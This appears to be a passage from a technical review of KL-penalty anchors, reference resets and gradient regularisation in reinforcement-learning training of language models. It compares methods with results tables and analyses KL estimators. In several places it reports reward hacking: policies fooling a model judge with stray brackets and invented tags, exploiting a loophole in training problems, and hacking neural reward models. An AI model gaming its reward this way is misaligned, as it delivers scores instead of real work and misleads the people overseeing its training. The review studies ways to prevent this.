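| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
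| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B. The results have no error bars, but a 16-point gain is much larger than the variation between ordinary PPO runs in the 2025 paper, where three runs with Pythia 1B, each with its own initial model and reward model, had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

The 8-point gain is less certain. On the same task and with the same gold model, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama got 47.3% from PPO with Pythia 2.8B, 21 points below the result here for GRPO with a fixed anchor, so changing the algorithm and tuning β made far more difference than resets did.

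Resets did not improve Qwen 1.5B beyond 82%. The 2025 method reached 89.6% with the same model by retraining the reward model, so there was room to improve.

TR-DPO was between 1.4 points worse and 1.8 points better than ordinary DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their largest gains from resets on this same task, so this result adds to the suspicion that variation between single runs produced some of those gains. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets don't help DPO because it has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. Gorbatovski and colleagues' own explanation for TR-DPO can't account for the gains with GRPO, because GRPO doesn't train on a fixed dataset.

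### The same proxy reward but more gold reward

An appendix compares two Pythia 1B runs, one with a frozen anchor at β = 0.06 and one with resets at β = 0.3. In the ideal case, the reset run catches up with the frozen-anchor run after five rounds. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had about the same proxy reward, roughly as predicted, although the reset run should have been slightly ahead because it had completed six rounds, equivalent to a fixed penalty of 0.05. Despite the similar proxy rewards, the reset run's gold reward was much higher.

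This is the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty, which raised the proxy reward at a given KL and left the gold reward unchanged. It also means the two runs produced different policies, because if both had reached the tilted policy, they would have scored the same on every reward, including the gold one. Resets must therefore have changed the path of training in a way that doesn't show up in the proxy reward.

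Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) confirmed in *Wrong the Same Way* that the path can matter this much. They trained a tiny network on multiplication with a checker that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each question. Exact optimisation with a KL penalty wouldn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which was 13% in the initial model. In practice, two learning rates both brought the checker's reward almost to its maximum, but this share rose by an average of 3 percentage points with the smaller rate and 60 with the larger one.

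The penalty in the GRPO runs may itself have departed from the ideal case. Ackermann and colleagues put it in the loss, using the standard estimate from TRL, a software library whose GRPO code normally uses Schulman's corrected estimate of KL. Differentiating that estimate gives (1 − π₀/π) · ∇ log π. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), not of KL(π‖π₀). For a response of one token, the best policy under such a penalty is

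π(y) = π₀(y) · β / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Compared with a tilted policy that has the same average reward, this one gives more probability to both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring responses. Several rounds with a strong penalty come closer to the exponential tilt than one round with a weak penalty. A proxy is most likely to be wrong about the responses it scores highest, so resets might help partly by putting less weight on those extremes. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to do by repeating the sweep with the penalty subtracted from the reward instead.

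### The flatness explanation

Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead the policy to places where the reward model is more accurate. As evidence, they tracked three quantities during a reset run with Pythia 1B. The first is the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the average proxy reward changes with the weights. The second is sharpness, which they estimated by adding 32 random disturbances to the weights and recording the largest drop in reward. The third is the proxy's error on the current policy's responses. To measure it, they sampled pairs of responses, had the gold model label them, and computed the standard training loss for reward models.

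After each reset, the gradient norm and the reward rose quickly. The gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's error fell only after the reward had levelled off, so the next round began with a proxy that was more accurate for the current policy. This would explain why long intervals work better, since a reset as soon as the reward stops rising would come before these improvements.

In theory, noisy gradient descent tends to drift towards regions where the gradient is small. These regions tend to be flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. If the reward is insensitive to the weights, it should also be insensitive to small changes in the response, so two similar responses will rarely get very different proxy scores. If the true reward changes gradually, a large gap between the scores of two similar responses means that one of the scores must be wrong.

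The last step comes with a formula. Suppose that two responses count as close if they are within a distance δ, and that the true reward can differ by at most L·δ between them. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are close but have proxy scores more than K apart, where K is larger than L·δ. Then the proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · [σ(K) − σ(L·δ)]² · P.

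For example, suppose K = 2 and L·δ = 0.5. Then the logistic function gives σ(K) = 0.881 and σ(L·δ) = 0.622, so if a tenth of all pairs are of this kind, the excess loss is at least 0.013. Even with suspicious pairs this common, the guaranteed error is small compared with the loss of 0.693 for a reward model that gives every response the same score.

The formula also gives only a lower bound on the loss. Sharp regions are guaranteed to have some error, but in flat regions the bound can fall to zero while the actual loss stays large. For example, a reward model that overrates every long answer by the same amount is perfectly flat and still wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that favouring flat regions in such a case could even cause reward hacking.

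The proofs make assumptions that language models don't satisfy. The policy must be a normal distribution with fixed spread over a continuous space of actions, as for a robot that chooses how far to turn a wheel. The proxy must be smooth, and the true reward must change gradually along some distance between responses. Text has no obvious distance of this kind, since adding "not" to a summary changes only a few characters but can make it false. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring closeness in meaning instead, which is reasonable for summaries but harder to apply to a mathematics problem with one right answer.

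The measured fall in error could also come partly from lower confidence, because the loss depends on how confident the proxy is as well as on how often it ranks two responses correctly. For a proxy that ranks 60% of pairs correctly, narrowing the gap between every pair's scores from 2 to 0.5 lowers the average loss from 0.93 to 0.67 without improving the ranking. Scores should be close together in flat regions, so this effect could be present there. Reporting how often the proxy and the gold model agree on the better response would separate lower confidence from better ranking.

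### Penalising the gradient directly

If flatness is what matters, a team can aim for it without resets. *Gradient regularisation* drops the KL penalty and maximises

E[r(x,y)] − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient with respect to the weights, and γ sets the strength. The gradient of the new term involves second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two ordinary gradients, one at the current weights and one after a tiny trial step in the direction that lowers the reward. The difference between the two shows how quickly the slope is changing. They reuse the same responses for both gradients. In one of their setups this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

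At the foot of a sharp peak in the reward, where the slope gets steeper on the way up, the gradient regularisation term pushes the policy back down if the slope steepens fast enough for the chosen γ. Otherwise, it only slows the climb. Near the top, where the slope gets gentler, the term pulls the policy towards the peak. Gradient regularisation can therefore keep a policy away from a sharp peak but can't get it off one.

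Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with the other methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, provided the preference labels and judged the final responses against reference answers. They stopped each run early based on its win rate on training prompts. The table gives test win rates in percent for Qwen 2.5 models.

| Model size | Initial model | No penalty | Fixed KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
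|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Resets lost their advantage when compared with a tuned fixed penalty, matching it on the two smaller models and falling 3.6 points behind on the largest. Short runs may be one reason. The 0.5B and 3B models trained for at most 500 steps, which leaves time for only two resets at the usual interval, and early stopping may have ended some runs sooner. Early stopping also helps the fixed penalty, because it avoids any damage reward hacking would have done later.

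Gradient regularisation did best at every model size. On the 3B model, it beat the fixed penalty by 6.4 points. Unequal tuning doesn't explain this lead, because the team tried one value of γ for gradient regularisation, compared with two of β for the fixed penalty and three for resets.

The 1.5B row shows the middle result of three repeats, each with a newly trained initial model and reward model. The fixed penalty scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, and gradient regularisation scored 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%. Results varied far more between repeats than between methods. Resets averaged 30.6% and the fixed penalty 30.4%, while gradient regularisation averaged about two points higher.

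Resets beat the fixed penalty only in the third repeat, which had the most accurate reward model, and lost to it in the other two. This doesn't fit the flatness account of resets very well, because if resets work by steering the policy away from the reward model's errors, they should help most when the reward model is poor. Gradient regularisation did follow that pattern, and its advantage over resets was clearest where the reward model was weaker.

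A result from the summarisation task is even harder to reconcile with this account. In tests of implementation details with Pythia 1B, the best win rate for gradient regularisation was 58.4%, below the tuned fixed penalty's 62.2% and 20 points below resets. These were single runs, probably with less tuning than the main experiments. But if resets work because they regularise the gradient indirectly, regularising it directly should recover much of the gain, and here it recovered none. Flatness may well be useful, but it may not be the main reason resets work.

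Gradient regularisation also did well in training on school mathematics problems. In one experiment, a small language model judged each response against the right answer. Without any penalty, a 1.5B policy learned to get high scores from the judge with stray brackets and invented tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. When an exact check of the answer replaced the judge, the results were much closer: 72.9% without a penalty, 72.4% with the KL penalty and 75.7% with gradient regularisation. The team didn't tune β or γ for these experiments, so the KL penalty may have been far from its best setting.

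Another group, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), reported less favourable results for gradient regularisation in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, then measured the true reward on problems without it. With ordinary training, the true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data. With gradient regularisation, it peaked at 0.509 and was 0.39 after one pass. Both were at zero after two passes. A policy that always uses the loophole gets full marks on every training problem, and small changes to its weights probably wouldn't alter that. The loophole may therefore be the kind of flat but wrong optimum that Ackermann and colleagues warned about. Gradient regularisation can delay reaching such an optimum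 but doesn't steer the policy away from it.

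## Moving anchors in reasoning training

Verifiable rewards remove much of the usual reason for keeping a policy close to its initial model, because comparing an answer with a known one stays equally accurate throughout training, while a learned reward model gets less accurate as responses become less familiar. A checker can still have a loophole, as in Deng and colleagues' mathematics problems. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used only rules to reward reasoning because it had seen policies hack neural reward models in large runs. It later added preference rewards for general conversation, but because more steps with them risked reward hacking, it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, a limit on training time rather than KL.

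Reasoning runs also tend to be longer and change the model more. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model for 10,400 steps, about seven times as many as in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### How a tiny penalty can hold training back

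Reasoning recipes that keep a KL penalty often set β to 0.001 or less. In theory, a penalty this small should hardly matter. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, exact optimisation at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^1000. The policy also wouldn't have to move far from the initial model. If the initial model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a policy restricted to its right responses has a KL divergence from it of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

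Real policies can move much further than that because their responses are long. If a policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token over a 10,000-token response, the KL is 500 nats, and at β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.5, half the reward for a right answer. Very little of that movement can be necessary for getting answers right, but the penalty grows with all of it. Resetting the anchor brings the penalty back to zero, which gives the policy room to move further that an ideal policy wouldn't need.

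### Training without a penalty

One response is to drop the penalty. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty. DAPO relies on a looser upper clip, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and it skips prompts where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open model families from 2025, among those that also omit the penalty, and note that the penalty may not improve the result.

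Small experiments partly support this. *AGPO* (2026) compared KL penalties (β) of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training without a penalty gave the best single-attempt accuracy on all five benchmarks, 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than with β = 0.001. The chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts changed by less than a point. However, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps without a penalty, so the best setting for a short run may not be best for a long one.

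*Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write code for graphics processors. Because the model was producing nonsensical and repetitive text, the team added a KL penalty of 0.001, but this made the reward level off. Aggressively limiting the size of each gradient worked better.

A frozen anchor also protects only what the initial model could already do. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared KL penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 with replay, which trains again on the policy's earlier successes. On mathematics, both penalties limited what the model learned and still left it with more lasting losses than replay did. On programming, where the initial model could solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply limited further gains. An updated anchor should protect more, because it includes abilities gained earlier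 in training.

### Replacing the anchor during a long run

*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) kept a KL penalty coefficient of 0.0001 and reset the anchor whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. The initial model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses. Training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU hours over eight successive runs.

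NVIDIA's team accepts that models naturally diverge when they learn long chains of reasoning, but thinks this usual argument for dropping the KL penalty applies mainly to pretrained models without supervised fine-tuning. Their model could already reason coherently, and they wanted the penalty to keep its responses varied. In a comparison of GRPO runs, the entropy of the model's token choices collapsed early when nothing was done to preserve it. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 reduced the problem, as did DAPO's looser clipping and an entropy bonus.

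The best evidence that the resets helped comes from the first two runs. When the team extended the first run, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, performance continued to improve with the same training settings. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, which includes running averages of past gradients, and that alone could have stabilised training. Most later resets coincided with other changes, such as new data, a penalty for responses that never ended, or twice as many samples per prompt. The validation set also included parts of the benchmarks in the final evaluation, so some of the reported gains may come from using it to choose when to intervene.

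*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes the same kind of reset in ProRL. The survey's explanation is that KL from a frozen anchor comes to dominate the objective after a few hundred steps.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI instead replaced the anchor with the latest policy every 400 steps, which divided the run into 26 rounds. It set β to 0.001, so in the ideal case the last round is equivalent to a fixed penalty with a β of about 0.00004. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used the same β and interval, with a very loose clip that let the probability ratio rise to 11. The clip's lower limit was −9, which had no effect because the ratio can't be negative. The penalty towards a recent anchor was therefore one of the few explicit limits on how fast the policy could change.

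The shortest useful interval is a single batch, which makes the anchor the policy that generated the current samples. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used this for its GRPO baseline, with β = 0.04, in experiments that trained networks from scratch and so had no initial model worth preserving. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a response. This penalty has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, because the policy and the anchor are still identical. It limits later steps on the same batch, much as PPO's clip does, but does not limit the total distance from the initial model. Zhang and Ba also cite Moonshot AI's Kimi models as an example of large-scale training that still uses KL.

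### The lag behind an EMA anchor

An EMA anchor, like the one in WARP, avoids sudden resets. Zhang and Ba's equations also show how quickly the lag between the policy's weights and the anchor's settles. In a single direction in weight space, let s be the step that the policy would take without a penalty. The lag then follows

lag_(t+1) = (1 − μ − c) · lag_t + s,

where μ is the anchor's update rate, and c is the learning rate times β times the sensitivity of the policy's output. The anchor reduces the lag by a fraction μ at each step, and the penalty reduces it by a fraction c. The lag settles where these reductions cancel the new step, at s/(μ + c).

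With μ = 0.01, c = 0.09 and distance measured in units of s, the lag is 1 after the first step, 6.5 after ten and 9.9 after 44, and it settles at 10. After 1,000 steps the policy has moved 109 units, whereas with a frozen anchor it would have stopped at about 11.

The lag is stable if the factor 1 − μ − c lies between −1 and 1. At c = 1.2 the factor is −0.21, so the lag overshoots and undershoots a few times before it settles. At c = 2 the factor is −1.01, so the swings grow by 1% per step and are about 145 times larger after 500 steps. The stability limit for c is 1.99, compared with 2 for a frozen anchor, so moving the anchor barely reduces stability, and a high learning rate or a high β is a much bigger risk.

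Zhang and Ba recommend moving the anchor by 1% every ten steps, or about 0.1% per step. Under the ideal formula for an EMA anchor, this halves the equivalent fixed penalty after about 1,000 steps, compared with 400 under DeepSeek's schedule.

### KL per response or per token

PPO implementations usually put the KL penalty in the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss. A penalty in the reward covers the whole response, so each token's update depends on how much the policy and the anchor differ on that token and all later ones. GRPO's loss has a separate KL term for each token, so a token's update depends only on the difference at that position.

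The whole-response version gives the true gradient of the RLHF objective. The token version does not account for how an early token can lead to text on which the two models disagree, so it does not train exactly towards the tilted policy. The equivalent penalties above are therefore rough guides for these recipes.

The correct gradient, however, discourages long reasoning, because each additional token usually adds to the KL. If the drift is 0.05 nats per token, 5,000 more tokens increase the penalty by 0.25 at β = 0.001. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, that outweighs a 20-percentage-point gain in accuracy. Huang, Wu and colleagues say this is why reasoning training often puts the penalty in the loss.

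Zhang and Ba also recommend the token version. Their experimental evidence is a comparison with WARP on questions that a model answers using a search engine. WARP, which penalises whole responses, averaged 10.6%, and ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2%. WARP differs from GRPO in several other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the KL term.

### Estimates with the wrong gradient

A KL estimate that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient for training the policy if the software simply differentiates each sample's estimate. Changing the weights also changes which samples the policy produces, and this method leaves out that effect.

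Suppose there are two possible next tokens, A and B. The anchor gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The table shows what each estimator gives on average over the policy's samples. The gradient is with respect to the logit of A, and a positive value means the penalty pushes A's probability back down.

| Estimator, with w = anchor's probability / policy's probability | Average value | Average gradient |
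|---|---|---|
| Exact KL(policy‖anchor) | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| K1: −log w | 0.193 | 0 |
| K2: (log w)²/2 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| K3, Schulman's correction: −log w + w − 1 | 0.193 | 0.300 |
| K4: −log w with a corrected gradient | 0.193 | 0.222 |

K1, the plain log-ratio, works for plotting a frontier but not as a loss, because its gradient averages zero. K2 has the right gradient but the wrong value. K3 has the gradient of KL(anchor‖policy), as in Ackermann and colleagues' runs. Zhang and Ba's K4 multiplies the log-ratio by the policy's probability divided by a copy of itself that the software treats as a constant. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient supplies the part missing from K1's gradient.

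The error in K3's gradient grows as the policy becomes more certain. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.99, the gradient of KL(policy‖anchor) is only 0.045, while K3's is 0.49, about eleven times as large. DeepSeek-AI and NVIDIA both define their penalty with K3. If their software differentiates it directly, as GRPO code usually does, this error may partly explain why a frozen anchor holds back a confident policy so strongly. K3 could also explain some of the sudden jumps in KL that NVIDIA's team saw before resets, since it can become very large when even one sampled token has almost no probability under the policy.

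### How much of the gain comes from the anchor

Amini and colleagues reduced noise by computing the exact KL at every position. During training, this requires storing numbers for the whole vocabulary, which is typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens in current models. Zhang and Ba's *top-k* estimator computes the exact contribution of only the k most likely tokens, usually 32. It then samples one of the remaining tokens and weights its contribution by their total probability. A correction term whose value is always zero removes a remaining bias in the gradient.

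They combined this estimator with an EMA anchor and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. The table shows percent accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and average accuracy over seven datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| GRPO | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| EMA anchor | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| EMA anchor, top-k KL(policy‖anchor) | 36.0 | 36.4 |
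| The same without the gradient correction | 45.6 | 42.5 |
| EMA anchor, top-k KL(anchor‖policy) | 45.8 | 42.3 |

On HotpotQA, the full method scored 45.8%, compared with 29.7% for GRPO. The anchor accounts for 4.8 points of this 16.1-point gain and the estimator for the other 11.3, though the split could depend on the order in which the team added them. The team also reports that the recommended EMA anchor beat a frozen one when both used the top-k estimator, so the anchor seems to help with or without that estimator.

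The direction of the KL made a surprisingly large difference. An accurate version of the RLHF penalty, KL(policy‖anchor), added little. Leaving its gradient biased worked much better, because the bias moves probability from the most likely tokens to the rest and so keeps the policy more random. KL(anchor‖policy) did about as well as the biased version without needing the bias. On average, K3 already pushes the policy in the same direction as KL(anchor‖policy), but it can only use tokens that the policy samples. The top-k version covers the anchor's most likely tokens at every position, including those that the policy has nearly stopped using.

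On mathematics, the same method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts also rose. Zhang and Ba credit the EMA anchor for the gain in accuracy, but their results table labels the run with the name of the full method, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the anchor. They also found that some penalty was necessary, because training all of the model's weights without one led to collapse.

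### When a recent anchor doesn't help

Huang, Wu and colleagues tested almost directly whether a better anchor can fix a failing run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 37.1% after 140 steps and then fell. The reward correctly reflected whether each answer was right throughout training, so the policy had probably learned behaviors that worked on the training problems but didn't transfer to other problems.

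Training resumed from the best checkpoint, which also served as the anchor. KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline in performance. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. When the anchor was the initial model instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

Several differences in setup could explain why this test's results contrast so sharply with NVIDIA's. NVIDIA trained on about eight times as many problems, from a much wider range of subjects, which leaves less room for overfitting. It also repeatedly cleared the optimiser's state and reset the anchor, while this test used one well-chosen anchor.

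Huang, Wu and colleagues blame the direction of the KL, since KL(policy‖anchor) barely penalises a policy for losing good ways of solving a problem. Their measurements fit this explanation, as stronger penalties greatly reduced KL(policy‖anchor) but had much less effect on KL(anchor‖policy). But their main runs used K3, whose average gradient is that of KL(anchor‖policy), and K2 gave similar results. The problem is more likely that neither estimator can restore a solution the policy no longer samples.

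Their remedy, ARMOR, drops the penalty and adds one correct response from the anchor to each group of samples. It also optimises a mixture of the policy and the anchor, which allows larger updates towards responses that the anchor supports. After 200 more steps, accuracy had risen to 43.0% on AIME 2024 and from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more reliable because the team used AIME 2024 to choose the checkpoints. Within ARMOR, resetting the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peaks than never resetting it. A recent anchor was therefore useful as a source of examples, even though penalising divergence from it had failed.

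Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, is more cautious about resets. The book collects failures from training runs on one or a few GPUs. In one typical failure, the reward rises and KL from the anchor grows without limit, while accuracy on held-out problems falls, usually between steps 100 and 300. Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001. In a summary table, Verma also suggests refreshing the anchor about every 100 steps, but the main text limits this advice to algorithms designed for a moving anchor. If the anchor is meant to preserve the initial model's abilities, refreshing it weakens that protection, and Verma would rather keep it fixed, raise β or stop earlier. Verma offers no controlled comparison to support this advice, but the concern is sound. A reset also returns the reported KL to zero, which hides the warning sign Verma describes.

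Some tasks require moving far from the initial model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, taught models that reasoned in English to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai. They gradually raised the share of reasoning steps that had to be in the new language from 10% to 95%. A penalty towards the initial model slowed the switch, so they reset the anchor whenever the KL term exceeded 0.2, and used a β of 0.001. GRPO software usually reports this term as an average per token. If theirs does, 0.2 corresponds to 800 nats over a 4,000-token response. Multiplied by β, that is a penalty of 0.8, compared with a bonus of only 0.1 for using the right language.

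Removing both the resets and the penalty substantially reduced performance. This is evidence against training without a KL penalty, at least for this task. It doesn't show what the resets added, because the ablation had no run with the penalty and a frozen anchor.

### Distance from the initial model

It is hard to tell from these experiments whether a moving anchor improved accuracy at the same KL or just allowed more KL, because none of them includes a plot of accuracy against KL from the initial model, like the one Ackermann and colleagues drew for summaries. NVIDIA's team tracked KL to the current anchor, Huang, Wu and colleagues measured it from their best checkpoint, and Zhang and Ba compared only accuracy in their main results.

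Most of these teams want accuracy, so they may not mind a large KL. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL from the initial model predicts forgetting, and a policy that has drifted by hundreds of nats to gain what a few nats could provide may have lost other abilities. Measuring the KL also takes little compute. NVIDIA released its final model, and the initial model is public too, so anyone could sample responses from the final model and compute their probabilities under both. That would give only one point. Drawing the frontier would require the intermediate checkpoints and runs at several fixed penalties that start from the same model and use the same data.
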